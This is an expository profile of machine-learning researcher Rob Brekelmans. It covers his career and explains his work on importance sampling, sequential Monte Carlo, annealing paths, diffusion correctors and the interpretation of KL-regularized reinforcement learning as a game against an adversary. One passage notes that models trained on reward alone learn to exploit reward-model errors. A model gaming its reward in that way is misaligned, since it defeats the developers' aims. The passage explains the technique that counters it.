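# Rob Brekelmans: career and research from USC's Information Sciences Institute to the Vector Institute

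## Career, and the probability tools his work shares

Rob Brekelmans is a machine-learning researcher who works on sampling from difficult probability distributions. He interned with a safety team at the AI company DeepMind in 2021, received his doctorate from the University of Southern California (USC) in 2022, and became a postdoctoral fellow at the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto, that July. Much of his doctoral work concerns paths that lead gradually from a distribution that is easy to sample from to one that is hard to sample from. His internship led to an explanation of why a common penalty in reinforcement learning makes an agent robust. At Vector, he has worked on steering language models and finding their rare bad outputs. He did nearly all of this work with collaborators.

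Brekelmans studied mathematics at the University of Pennsylvania from 2006 to 2010, then traded stock options at Susquehanna International Group in Philadelphia until March 2014. He describes the job on his CV as market making in options on natural gas and Treasury funds, with company training in probability, behavioral economics and poker. He then did a master's in computing science at Imperial College London in 2014–15. According to an older CV, Björn Schuller advised his thesis on how neural activity relates to facial movements in emotional response, a subject far from his later work.

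In August 2016 he began a PhD in computer science at USC's Information Sciences Institute, advised by Greg Ver Steeg and Aram Galstyan. From May 2017 to December 2021 he was also a research assistant there on Data Driven Discovery, a project of the US defense research agency DARPA. The project aimed to automate the search for a good machine-learning pipeline for a given dataset and prediction task, and Brekelmans implemented methods for its planning system. He spent the summer of 2018 on a fellowship at Los Alamos National Laboratory, learning tree-structured models with some hidden variables.

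Brekelmans did his DeepMind internship virtually in the summer of 2021. Tim Genewein hosted him in the AI Safety Analysis team, which Pedro Ortega led. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022) published the project as *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*. Brekelmans finished his PhD in May 2022 with a thesis on the geometry of paths between distributions.

The Vector Institute's *Rob Brekelmans* page lists him as a Distinguished Postdoctoral Fellow. His hosts there are Alireza Makhzani and Roger Grosse. He and Stephen Zhao of the University of Toronto shared first authorship of *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024), which won a best-paper award at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences.

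His present position is less certain. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) listed his affiliation as Vector in October 2025. In January 2026, his homepage still described him as a postdoctoral fellow there and "currently on the job market". His May 2026 preprint with Ver Steeg, who is now at the University of California, Riverside, is *Discrete Stochastic Localization for Non-autoregressive Generation* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). It lists a university for six of its seven authors and no affiliation for Brekelmans, which is consistent with his having left Vector but does not establish it.

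### Target distributions

The papers all address the problem of sampling from a particular distribution, called the target distribution. The relative probabilities of its outcomes can be calculated, but the probabilities themselves cannot.

Suppose a language model can give only two replies to a question, a long one with probability 0.8 and a short one with probability 0.2. To multiply the odds of the short reply by four, its developers keep the long reply's score at 0.8 and raise the short reply's from 0.2 to 0.8. These scores add up to 1.6, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing both by 1.6 gives the target distribution, 0.5 for each reply, and 1.6 is its normalizing constant.

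With two replies the sum is easy. A real model builds its reply from tokens (words or pieces of words), choosing from tens of thousands at each step. With a vocabulary of 50,000 there are about 10^47 replies of ten tokens, too many to add up their scores. In a 2025 toy experiment, Zhao and colleagues got the exact total probability of a small model's bad outputs by capping outputs at two tokens, and by their count even that took about 50,000 samples. The score of any single reply is still easy to compute.

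In a technical blog post, *Posterior Inference in Sequential Models with Soft Value Guidance*, Brekelmans describes several places the factor of four could come from, including a hard constraint (such as keeping only correct answers to a reasoning question), a classifier's probability that the output belongs to some class, or a reward. The same treatment extends to diffusion models, which generate images or molecules by removing noise step by step, and to physical systems whose energy function fixes the relative probability of each state. He also notes that this can be harder than ordinary generative modeling because there are no samples from the target to begin with, whereas a model that learns to produce photographs can train on existing photographs.

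Any approximate method needs a measure of how far off it is. The usual one is the KL divergence. For distributions p and q,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)],

where the sum runs over all outcomes x and the logarithm is natural. It is zero when p and q are equal and positive otherwise. It is also asymmetric. With the target (0.5, 0.5) as p and the original model (0.8, 0.2) as q it comes to 0.223, and with the two swapped, to 0.193. The gap looks harmless here, but it can be enormous. Consider a sampler that only ever gives the long reply. With the sampler as p and the target as q, the divergence is log 2, or 0.693. With the target as p it is infinite, because the target gives half its probability to a reply that the sampler never produces. Minimizing the divergence with the sampler in first place therefore tolerates a sampler that finds one good region and ignores the rest. Minimizing it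 with the target in first place pushes the sampler to cover everything. Researchers call the first mode-seeking and the second mass-covering.

### Importance sampling

The simplest way around the missing constant is to draw samples from some easier distribution, the proposal, and correct for the mismatch afterward. Each sample gets a weight:

weight = (target's unnormalized score) / (proposal's probability).

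If the original model is the proposal in the example, the long reply has weight 0.8/0.8 = 1 and the short one has weight 0.8/0.2 = 4. Ten draws will contain about eight long replies and two short ones, so each kind has a total weight of 8. Dividing by the overall total of 16 gives one half each, matching the target. To get a single approximate sample from the target, one picks among the ten draws with probability proportional to weight. The average weight, 16/10 = 1.6, gives the normalizing constant without a sum over all the outcomes.

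That average is an unbiased estimate, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions, as long as the proposal can produce every outcome that the target allows. (Estimates that divide by the total weight, like the one-half above, have a bias that shrinks as the number of samples grows.) An unbiased estimate can still be badly wrong in almost every individual run. If the short reply instead had probability 0.001 and a multiplier of 999, the target would still be half and half, and the normalizing constant would be 1.998. Ten draws from the original model would contain no short reply 99% of the time. The estimate of the constant would then be exactly 1, and the short reply would appear to have zero probability under the target. In most of the remaining cases, the draws would include a single short reply with a weight of 999, and the estimate would be about 101.

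Drawing more samples improves the estimate slowly, while a better proposal helps much more. If the proposal gave each reply probability 0.5, both weights would equal 1.998 and one draw would give the constant exactly. Zhao and colleagues note in the 2024 paper that whenever the proposal matches the target, every weight equals the normalizing constant and the variance is zero. Much of the research that uses these methods is some form of search for better proposals.

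### Sequential Monte Carlo

Importance sampling passes judgment only on finished outputs. For a long text that is wasteful, since a reply may have gone irretrievably wrong by its fifth token and the method will still pay for the other two hundred. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) checks along the way. It needs an intermediate target for each length, which scores the first token, the first two tokens, and so on, with the real target in last place. It then keeps a fixed number of partial sequences and repeats a cycle:

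1. Extend each partial sequence by one token drawn from the proposal.
2. Weight it by its score after the new token, divided by the product of its score before and the proposal's probability for that token.
3. Resample: draw a new set of the same size, with replacement and in proportion to the weights.

Suppose four partial sequences have weights 4, 2, 1 and 1. On average, resampling gives the first sequence two copies, the second one copy, and the last two half a copy each, so in practice one of the last two often disappears. The four resulting sequences then have equal weight again, and the next token is drawn for each. Copies of the same sequence start out identical and diverge as new tokens are drawn. Implementations may skip resampling (step 3) when the weights are still fairly even. If they always skip it, SMC is just importance sampling.

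Multiplying the average weights from all the steps gives an estimate of the normalizing constant. This estimate is also unbiased as long as the final target is correct, although poor intermediate targets make it less accurate. An easy mistake is to score partial sequences by the original model's probabilities and also use that model as the proposal. Every weight before the last step is then 1, so resampling does not favor any partial sequence over another.

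The ideal score for a partial sequence would be its true probability under the target, which depends on how well the rest of the text is expected to turn out. A target based only on scores for complete replies gives no direct information about this expected outcome, which is called the value in reinforcement learning.

### Rewards, penalties and the soft value

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes actions and receives a reward, a number that measures how good the result was. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself. Usually a second model, trained to predict human preferences, gives a single reward for the complete reply, so the whole reply can be treated as one action.

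Training a model on reward alone tends to go badly. It learns to exploit errors in the reward model, and its text becomes degenerate or repetitive. The common remedy is policy regularization, which subtracts a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy, typically the model as it was before this training began. Write π for the policy, π₀ for the reference policy and r for the reward. The objective is then to maximize

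(average of r under π) − (1/β) KL(π‖π₀).

A larger β gives the reward more weight relative to the penalty, which weakens the regularization. Brekelmans and colleagues study a more general form of this objective, with rewards at every step and penalties besides the KL divergence, and interpret it as a game against an adversary. If the reference policy is uniform, the penalty amounts to a bonus for randomness, known as "maximum entropy" regularization and common in robotics and games.

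The problem has an exact solution:

π\*(x) = π₀(x) exp(β r(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(x) exp(β r(x)).

That is, take the reference policy's probability for each reply, multiply it by exp(β × reward), and renormalize. The blog post gets there by calculus, setting a derivative to zero. A shorter route is to solve the formula for r, which gives r(x) = (1/β) [log(π\*(x)/π₀(x)) + log Z], and to put this into the objective. The terms in π₀ cancel, and what remains is

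(1/β) log Z − (1/β) KL(π‖π\*).

Only the second term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and vanishes only when its two distributions are equal, so the best policy is π\* and the best attainable score is (1/β) log Z. This maximum is the soft value. (The post folds β into the reward, so there the soft value is simply log Z.)

The two-reply example is a case of this, with a reward of 0 for the long reply and log 4, about 1.386, for the short one. At β = 1 the multipliers are 1 and 4, the optimal policy picks each reply half the time, and the soft value is log 1.6, or 0.470. The optimal policy's average reward of 0.693 minus its penalty of 0.223 gives the same 0.470. Always giving the short reply would earn the full 1.386 but incur a penalty of 1.609, for a total below zero. Staying with the reference policy incurs no penalty and earns 0.277. This is 0.193 less than the soft value,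 and the gap equals the earlier KL divergence with the original model as the first argument, consistent with the formula.

| β | Multiplier on the short reply | Normalizing constant Z | Optimal probability of the short reply | Soft value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.33 | 0.365 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.6 | 0.50 | 0.470 |
| 2 | 16 | 4.0 | 0.80 | 0.693 |
| 4 | 256 | 52 | 0.98 | 0.988 |

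As β approaches zero, the policy approaches the reference policy, and the soft value approaches the reference policy's average reward, 0.277. As β grows, the policy concentrates on the best reply, and the soft value rises toward the maximum reward, 1.386.

So the policy that regularized training aims for is a target distribution in the earlier sense, and its soft value is 1/β times the logarithm of a normalizing constant. The same tools therefore apply in both fields. Training adjusts the model's parameters to bring it closer to π\*, which by the formula above means minimizing the KL divergence in its mode-seeking direction. Importance sampling and SMC leave the model unchanged and instead use computation to draw samples.

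The soft value also determines the ideal intermediate scores and proposal for SMC. For a partial reply, as for a prompt, it is calculated by averaging exp(β × reward) over the reference policy's possible completions, taking the logarithm and dividing by β. The ideal intermediate score is, up to a constant, the reference policy's probability of the partial reply times exp(β × soft value). The ideal proposal gives each possible next token the reference policy's probability times exp(β × the change in soft value that the token brings). Computing these values exactly would require the same intractable sum over continuations as before, so in practice they have to be estimated.

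## Paths between probability distributions: doctoral research and later work on diffusion models

Importance sampling can fail even between two simple bell curves. Suppose the proposal is the standard bell curve, exp(−x²/2), and the target is the same curve moved four units to the right, exp(−(x−4)²/2). Half of the target's probability lies above 4, where only about one proposal draw in 32,000 lands. The weights average 1, the correct ratio of the two normalizing constants, but their variance is about 8.9 million. Reducing the standard error to 1, as large as the ratio itself, would take about 8.9 million draws.

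A shift of one unit gives a variance of only 1.7, so annealed importance sampling, which Radford Neal introduced in 2001, covers the distance in stages. It draws a sample from the easy distribution and weights it by the ratio of the next distribution's score to the current one's. It then moves the sample with a few random steps suited to the new distribution, and repeats the weighting and moving at each stage. The product of the ratios is the sample's final weight. If the samples settle fully at each stage, four stages of one unit cut the variance from 8.9 million to about 54. SMC can use the same sequence, with resampling between stages. Much of Brekelmans's doctoral research concerned how to choose the intermediate distributions and how much error a given choice leaves.

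### The geometric path and thermodynamic integration

The usual choice is the geometric path. Write π̃₀ for the easy distribution's score, π̃₁ for the target's, and λ for the position between them:

π̃_λ(x) = π̃₀(x)^(1−λ) π̃₁(x)^λ.

In the example, this gives a bell curve centered at 4λ that moves from one end to the other. The regularized policies of the previous section also lie on such a path. If it starts at the reference policy and ends at the optimal policy for β = 1, its halfway point is the optimal policy for β = 0.5.

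Thermodynamic integration, a technique from statistical physics, uses such a path to compare the normalizing constants at its two ends:

log Z₁ − log Z₀ = ∫₀¹ E_λ[log(π̃₁(x)/π̃₀(x))] dλ,

where E_λ is the average over samples from the distribution at λ. The formula holds because the derivative of log Z_λ with respect to λ is exactly that average. It replaces one intractable sum with a series of averages that a sampler can estimate.

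For the two bell curves, the log ratio is 4x − 8. Its average at position λ is 16λ − 8, since the mean of x there is 4λ. The integral from 0 to 1 is 0, as it should be, because the curves have the same area. In practice one evaluates the integrand at a few positions and adds up rectangles. With rectangles whose height comes from their left edge, the results are:

- one step: −8
- two steps: ½ × (−8 + 0) = −4
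- four steps: ¼ × (−8 − 4 + 0 + 4) = −2

Using right edges gives 8, 4 and 2. The left sums are always lower bounds and the right sums upper bounds, because the integrand never decreases as λ increases. Its slope is the variance of the log ratio, which is never negative and is 16 in the example.

### Bounds for training generative models

The same integral can train a generative model with hidden variables, such as a variational autoencoder, which produces an image x from a hidden code z. The probability the model assigns to an image is a sum over all possible codes, and is therefore a normalizing constant. A second network, the encoder, produces likely codes for each image. Standard training maximizes a lower bound called the ELBO, which is the one-step left sum on the path from the encoder's distribution to the model's own. In 2019 Vaden Masrani, Tuan Anh Le and Frank Wood proposed using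 several steps, an approach they called the thermodynamic variational objective. They did not know how far the bound lay below the true value, and they chose the positions by a grid search that required a lot of computation. Adding more positions should have helped, but it often made the trained model worse.

Brekelmans began on these problems in a workshop paper, *Understanding Thermodynamic Variational Inference*, with his two advisers. He then joined forces with Masrani, and the two shared first authorship of the fuller treatment. Brekelmans, Masrani and colleagues (2020), in *All in the Exponential Family*, start from the observation that a geometric path between any two distributions is an exponential family, meaning a family of the form

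(starting distribution) × exp(parameter × statistic) / (normalizing constant).

Here λ is the parameter and the log density ratio is the statistic. The distributions at the two ends can be arbitrary, so standard results about exponential families apply to every such path. One result is that the gap between the lower bound and the true value equals the sum of the KL divergences from each distribution on the path to the next. Two unit-variance bell curves a distance d apart have divergence d²/2, so the example's gap is 8 for one step of length 4, 2 + 2 = 4 for two steps of length 2, and 4 × ½ = 2 for four steps of length 1, which matches the errors found above.

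Brekelmans and colleagues also replace the grid search by spacing the positions evenly in the integrand's height rather than in λ. Early in training, the encoder is poor and the integrand rises steeply near λ = 0 before flattening out, so most positions spaced evenly in λ fall on the flat part, where they are of little use. Finding a position with a given height is often hard, but here a single batch of encoder samples can be reweighted to estimate the height at any λ, and a binary search then finds the position. The method recalculates the positions after each pass through the training data. On Omniglot, a dataset of handwritten characters, one intermediate position chosen this way performed as well as the best of 25 fixed values, which was about 0.3.

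Using many positions still hurt results even when they were better spaced. A new way of estimating gradients largely fixed this and improved the trained models overall. The remaining weak point, acknowledged in the paper, is the reweighting. When the encoder matches the model poorly, a few samples carry nearly all the weight, and the estimates at larger λ become unreliable.

### Other paths, and the thesis

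Nothing requires the path to be geometric. In 2013 Roger Grosse, later one of Brekelmans's hosts at Vector, had proposed with Chris Maddison and Ruslan Salakhutdinov a path that averages the moments of the two ends. It worked better on some models but requires both ends to belong to the same exponential family. Masrani, Brekelmans and colleagues (2021), in *q-Paths*, sought alternatives that work for any pair of distributions. Masrani and Brekelmans were again joint first authors. Their path takes a power mean of the two scores at each point:

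π̃_{λ,q}(x) = [(1−λ) π̃₀(x)^(1−q) + λ π̃₁(x)^(1−q)]^(1/(1−q)).

As q approaches 1, this becomes the geometric path. At q = 0 it is the ordinary average, which fades one distribution out while fading the other in. Halfway along either path, the two bell curves' scores are averaged with equal weight. At x = 2, both scores are 0.135, and so is any mean of them. At x = 0, the scores are 1 and 0.0003, with a geometric mean of 0.018 and an ordinary average of 0.5. Almost none of the geometric path's distribution therefore remains in the starting region, while the ordinary average still has a hump at each end. Samples would still have to jump across the dip between those humps, which defeats the purpose of a path. With q = 0.9, the value at x = 0 is 0.040, and the distribution still has a single hump, though a somewhat broader one than on the geometric path.

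A workshop version, *Annealed Importance Sampling with q-Paths* (2020), found that q = 0.90 beat both extremes for a pair of bell curves of different widths. On harder problems, the useful values are much closer to 1. In the 2021 paper's main test, SMC sampled the parameters of a logistic regression and estimated the log normalizing constant of their distribution given the data. One dataset had medical records of 768 people, with eight features to predict diabetes, and the other had 208 sonar readings with 61 dimensions. Each run used 10,000 samples, and the reference value came from a much longer run. The table gives the median error over ten runs, with one round of random moves per stage.

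| Dataset | Spacing of λ | Geometric path | q chosen by a rule of thumb | Best of 20 values of q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diabetes | even, 10 stages | 79.02 | 80.64 | 10.77 |
| Diabetes | adaptive | 2.51 | 2.31 | 1.62 |
| Sonar | even, 10 stages | 228.7 | 217.92 | 93.33 |
| Sonar | adaptive | 20.17 | 18.15 | 15.32 |

A good q can help a great deal, but the best q in the last column was chosen by comparing the results with the reference value, which a user would not have. The rule of thumb, which needs only some initial samples, improved the results little and sometimes made them worse. Adaptive spacing, which picks each λ so that the samples' weights stay fairly even, improved the geometric path's results more than the best q did with even spacing. Masrani and colleagues conclude that a better rule for choosing q might bring further gains.

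Brekelmans titled his thesis *Information Geometry of Annealing Paths for Inference and Estimation*. Information geometry treats probability distributions as points in a space and uses divergences to compare them. Brekelmans describes his doctoral work as a study of this subject that culminated in a paper with Frank Nielsen of Sony, and that paper shows most clearly how the different paths fit together. Earlier work had found that each point on the geometric path minimizes a weighted average of KL divergences to the ends:

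(1−λ) KL(r‖π₀) + λ KL(r‖π₁), over all distributions r.

Halfway between the example's two curves, the curve centered at 2 minimizes the average divergence, giving a value of 2. Choosing either end instead gives 4. The minimum also equals the drop in the log normalizing constant from the ends to the halfway point, so the same function describes both the path's geometry and its normalizing constants.

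Brekelmans and Nielsen (2022), in *Variational Representations of Annealing Paths*, generalize this to any path built by transforming both scores with an increasing function, taking their weighted average, and undoing the transformation. The logarithm gives the geometric path, and a modified logarithm gives the q-paths. They prove that every such path minimizes an average divergence to its ends, for a family of divergences that depends on the transformation. Each path is also a geodesic, the counterpart of a straight line, in the corresponding geometry. These results show what each path is optimal for, but finding which one makes a particular sampler most accurate still requires experiments like the one above.

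Brekelmans also applied annealing to mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. For a model that generates x from z, calculating it requires the average log probability of x, which again involves normalizing constants. *Improving Mutual Information Estimation with Annealed and Energy-Based Bounds*, an ICLR 2022 paper that he led jointly with Sicong Huang, uses what Brekelmans calls extended state space importance sampling. This method treats a sampler's whole run, including the intermediate samples, as one draw from a larger space and gives that draw an importance weight. On average, an annealing run from the easy distribution to the target gives a lower bound on the log constant, and a reverse run from an exact target sample gives an upper bound. When the model generates both x and z, that z is the exact sample the reverse run needs.

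### Learning a path from snapshots

In the work above, both ends of the path are known and the researcher designs what lies between. At Vector, Brekelmans also worked on the reverse problem of inferring how a population moved between the times at which it was observed. A standard case is single-cell RNA sequencing, which destroys the cells it measures, so biologists have different cells at each time and cannot follow one cell as it develops.

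Kirill Neklyudov led the first of these papers, *Action Matching* (ICML 2023), with Brekelmans, Daniel Severo and Alireza Makhzani. The method trains a network to assign a number to each position and time, and the slope of this function is the estimated velocity of the population there. Training aims to minimize the squared difference between the estimated and true velocities. The true velocity is not observed, but it determines how the density changes over time. Integration by parts can therefore replace the unknown term with averages of the network's function over the first and last populations, and averages of the function's rate of change over time for the populations in between. These averages can all be estimated from samples. Brekelmans compares the method to flow matching, a common way to train generative models, and says that Action Matching has similar applications but makes fewer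 assumptions because it requires only samples.

Snapshots of a population don't determine how its individual members move. For example, a ring-shaped population looks the same whether it is still or rotating. Action Matching learns a velocity that is the gradient of a function, so it yields the motion with the least kinetic energy that fits the snapshots, which for the ring is no motion. The single-cell trajectories it recovers are therefore a hypothesis consistent with the data.

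*A Computational Framework for Solving Wasserstein Lagrangian Flows* (ICML 2024), with Neklyudov and Brekelmans as joint first authors, makes that assumption adjustable. Given a few snapshots of a population, the method searches for the path that passes through all of them while minimizing a quantity the user can choose to suit the dynamics. When that quantity is total kinetic energy, this is the classical problem of optimal transport, which is to move one distribution onto another with the least energy. Brekelmans presents these projects as a second kind of geometry on probability distributions, based on moving mass instead of on divergences. For the two bell curves, optimal transport follows the geometric path, since both slide the curve to the right at constant speed. The two paths generally differ when the distributions have different shapes.

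*Doob's Lagrangian* (NeurIPS 2024), which he co-led with Yuanqi Du and Michael Plainer, is about random trajectories with both ends fixed, such as a molecule's change from one stable shape to another. Ordinary simulations rarely produce such transitions, and the paper offers a way to sample them with less simulation.

### Correcting diffusion models

Geometric averages also appear in image generators. At each step of removing noise, a diffusion model uses a learned gradient, the direction in which the log density of noisy images rises fastest. To make images follow a text prompt more closely, most systems use classifier-free guidance, which combines the gradients of a model without the prompt and a model with it. For a guidance weight w, this is usually presented as sampling from

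(density without prompt)^(1−w) × (density with prompt)^w.

That is the formula for the geometric path, but w is typically well above 1, so guidance goes past the end of the path. Related methods multiply two models' densities to get outputs that are likely under both, or raise one density to a power to concentrate on its most probable outputs.

These recipes do not generally sample from the intended distribution. For example, squaring the density of a standard bell curve should halve its variance, but doubling the gradient in a standard diffusion sampler reduces it to one third.

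*Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion* (2025) keeps the familiar recipes and uses weights to correct their results. Marta Skreta, Tara Akhound-Sadegh and Viktor Ohanesian led the work jointly, and Brekelmans was one of nine authors. The method calculates how the density produced by a recipe drifts away from the intended one at each moment, and puts the difference into a weight for each sample. For guidance, the logarithm of the weight grows in proportion to w(w−1) times the squared difference between the two models' gradients. The sampler has already computed both gradients, so the weights add almost no computation. The method then applies SMC resampling to a batch of samples during part of the denoising process.

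For images, the team used Stable Diffusion XL with eight prompts, each describing two objects in different colors. Applied directly, the corrector filled each batch with nearly identical images, so the team ran 16 batches of 64 for each prompt and kept one image from each batch. In a second version, they shrank the weights and limited when resampling could happen, which left about 16 distinct images in one large batch.

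| Method | Samples run per prompt | Match to prompt (CLIP) | Predicted human preference (ImageReward) | Correct objects and colors (GenEval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary guidance, w = 7.5 | 16 | 36.71 | 0.87 | 0.16 |
| Corrector, w = 5.5 | 1,024 | 36.72 | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| Corrector with reduced weights, w = 5.5 | 1,024 | 37.85 | 1.13 | 0.28 |

The gains on objects and colors are large, but the corrected methods used 64 times as many samples. They also used a guidance weight chosen for them, while ordinary guidance used its default weight. A fairer comparison would generate 64 images with ordinary guidance for each one kept and select the best by automatic scoring.

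The physics test is more convincing because the intended distribution is known. The team trained a sampler for a system of 13 interacting particles at a temperature of 2, where training is easier, and then used it at 0.8. With the standard recipe, the corrector reduced the error in the distribution of distances between particles from 0.189 to 0.048, and the error in the energies from 14.7 to 6.3. A sampler trained directly at 0.8 had errors of 0.103 and 9.8. However, with another recipe, which changes the amount of noise, the corrector slightly increased one measure of energy error, from 6.5 to 7.0.

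In a third experiment, the models designed molecules to bind to two proteins at once, for 14 pairs of proteins. Docking software predicted how well each molecule would bind to each protein. With both densities squared, the corrector raised the average product of the two binding scores from 68.1 to 75.5, where higher is better. Diversity fell from 0.88 to 0.81, and the share of valid, unique molecules fell from 94% to 88%.

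The loss of diversity and the near-identical images both occur because, in high dimensions, the weights vary so much that resampling copies a few samples and discards the rest. Annealing was meant to ease this problem. The derivation also assumes that the learned gradients are exact, so errors in the model carry over into the weights.

In a May 2026 preprint, Wu and colleagues, including Brekelmans and Ver Steeg, apply diffusion to text. They represent each token as a point on a sphere plus noise, so that one network can remove noise from different tokens at different rates and in any order. Fine-tuning an existing model this way raised its score for resemblance to human text from 0.042 to 0.495 (real text scores 1) with the same 1,024-step sampler. Their formula for the log probability of a text is again an integral along a path, this time through noise levels, and with an ideal network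 every path gives the same value.

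## The DeepMind internship: policy regularization as a game against an adversary

Practitioners had seen that policies trained with regularization often still perform well when the task changes somewhat. In his DeepMind project, Brekelmans worked out which changes in the reward these policies can withstand, and how well. He was first author of the resulting paper, with Tim Genewein, Jordi Grau-Moya, Grégoire Delétang, Markus Kunesch, Shane Legg and Pedro Ortega, all of DeepMind.

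Brekelmans and colleagues show that maximizing the regularized objective gives the same policy as playing a game against an imaginary adversary who alters the rewards. The game is another way to interpret the same objective. It does not change training, but it provides a guarantee about rewards that differ from the training reward. The researchers consider this guarantee especially relevant when the training reward is an estimate, such as one learned from human preferences.

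### From a penalty to a budget

The derivation uses convex duality. A bowl-shaped curve is the upper edge of all its tangent lines, so one can replace the curve with a maximum over those lines. Applied to the KL penalty, this gives

(1/β) KL(π‖π₀) = max over Δr of { Σ π(x) Δr(x) − (1/β) [Σ π₀(x) exp(β Δr(x)) − 1] },

where Δr assigns a number to each action x. The objective subtracts the penalty, so the maximum turns into a minimum, and the agent's problem becomes

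max over π, min over Δr of { Σ π(x) [r(x) − Δr(x)] + (1/β) [Σ π₀(x) exp(β Δr(x)) − 1] }.

The agent chooses a policy, and the adversary then subtracts Δr(x) from the reward of each action. A negative Δr is an increase. The last term is a fee that the adversary pays, and it grows exponentially with the size of a cut. Setting the derivative to zero gives the adversary's best reply to any policy:

Δr(x) = (1/β) log [π(x)/π₀(x)].

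The adversary therefore cuts the reward of actions that the policy takes more often than the reference policy does, and raises the rest. With this reply the sum in the fee equals 1, so the fee is zero. That lets Brekelmans and colleagues drop the fee and give the adversary a fixed budget instead:

Σ π₀(x) exp(β Δr(x)) ≤ 1.

The altered rewards that the adversary can reach within this budget form the robust set. For every reward r′ in the set, the guarantee is

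(average of r′ under π) ≥ (average of r under π) − (1/β) KL(π‖π₀).

The right-hand side is the regularized objective, so the agent's training score is also a floor under its performance. The proof is short. Write B for the sum in the budget. Dividing π₀(x) exp(β Δr(x)) by B gives a probability distribution, and the KL divergence from π to that distribution cannot be negative. Written out, this means

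Σ π(x) Δr(x) ≤ (1/β) KL(π‖π₀) + (1/β) log B.

The left-hand side is the average reward the agent loses. Within the budget, log B is at most zero, so the loss never exceeds the penalty. Beyond the budget, the limit on the loss rises by (1/β) log B.

In a task with many steps, the budget applies separately in each state, so changing rewards less in one state does not let the adversary change them more in another. At the optimum, Δr equals the advantage of an action, which is the action's value (including later rewards) minus the soft value of the state. Subtracting Δr from the reward makes all actions in a state equally valuable. Game theorists call this indifference, a standard property of a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

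The paper extends these results to α-divergences, a family that includes the KL divergence. Some α-divergences can produce policies that never take certain actions, and indifference can then fail for those actions.

### An example with two actions

Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate the robust set with two actions that pay 1.1 and 0.8. Suppose the reference policy chooses each half the time. The optimal policies and the worst cases are then:

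| | Action 1, β = 1 | Action 2, β = 1 | Action 1, β = 10 | Action 2, β = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original reward | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Optimal probability | 0.574 | 0.426 | 0.953 | 0.047 |
| Worst-case Δr | 0.139 | −0.161 | 0.064 | −0.236 |
| Modified reward | 0.961 | 0.961 | 1.036 | 1.036 |

At β = 1 the policy earns 0.972 on the original rewards and incurs a penalty of 0.011, so its worst-case reward is 0.961. A policy that always takes action 1 would earn 1.1 on the original rewards, but the same adversary could cut that by almost log 2, or 0.693, by enormously raising the reward for the unused action 2, leaving about 0.407. Spreading its choices protects the agent because the adversary can cut the reward for one action only by raising the reward for another. At β = 10 the adversary is much weaker, and the worst-case cut to action 1 falls from 0.139 to 0.064.

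The guarantee does not apply when B is over budget. Suppose that at β = 1 the true reward for action 1 is 0.5 lower than the agent believed, while the reward for action 2 is 0.8, as expected. Then B is 1.32, over budget, and the agent's average reward is 0.685, far below 0.961. By the inequality above, the average reward for this B cannot be lower than 0.680, so this error reduces it almost as much as any error with the same B could.

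Any reward cut without a compensating increase goes over budget. The policy has a little slack, since action 1 could lose 0.019 before the average fell below the floor. Still, the robust set excludes the simplest kind of reward error, which is overrating one action and being right about the others.

### The grid world

The paper's sequential experiment uses a small grid in which the agent receives +5 for picking up a pill, −1 for stepping into water and nothing otherwise. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.99. The team trained agents with three strengths of entropy regularization and calculated the worst-case perturbation for every state and move.

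In the square to the left of the goal, the adversary lowers the reward for moving right, the best move, and raises it for moving up or down toward the water. The strongly regularized agent withstands large perturbations, but its regularized objective is lower. The weakly regularized agent follows an almost fixed route and withstands only small perturbations. The team also checked that the adversary had made all moves equally valuable in each state, which confirms that the policies were optimal.

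This illustrates the theory in a world small enough for exact calculation. It does not show how often a real reward model's errors fall inside the robust set.

### Earlier work, and a dispute over robustness

Ortega and Lee had already derived the imaginary adversary for a single decision with a KL penalty, along with the exponential fee and the indifference result, in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014). They started from an agent with too few resources to evaluate all its options, and interpreted its randomness as protection against bad outcomes.

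Ortega and Lee also connected the soft value to attitudes to risk. They allow β to be negative, and as it becomes more negative, the soft value falls from the average reward toward the lowest possible one. The DeepMind team's companion paper, *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), is about agents that learn without a model of their environment and consider the spread of possible rewards as well as the average.

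Three other groups had already studied sequences of decisions rather than single ones. One of them, Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), proved in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* that for any convex penalty, the optimal regularized policy is also optimal without the penalty for some worst-case reward. They wrote that reward in terms of state values. Brekelmans and colleagues show that, at the optimum, it equals the worst-case reward calculated from the policy's probabilities.

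Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, work in the other direction, starting from a set of possible rewards and deriving the penalty that protects against it. They also cover uncertainty about how actions change the state, and provide practical algorithms, which the DeepMind paper does not. For the KL penalty, their set limits the change in each action's reward separately. The DeepMind set is larger because it allows a bigger cut to one action's reward if rewards for others increase, although the worst case is the same.

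The dispute was with Eysenbach and Levine's *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021). They studied the bonus for randomness and, unlike the DeepMind team, tested robustness directly. In a simulated peg-insertion task, they searched for the worst displacement of the hole. When the hole was moved 1.5 or 2 centimeters, only the agent trained with the bonus still succeeded. They also proved that a larger bonus protects against a wider range of changes in the environment's dynamics. For changes in the reward, however, they reached the "somewhat surprising" conclusion in an appendix that a larger bonus makes a policy less robust.

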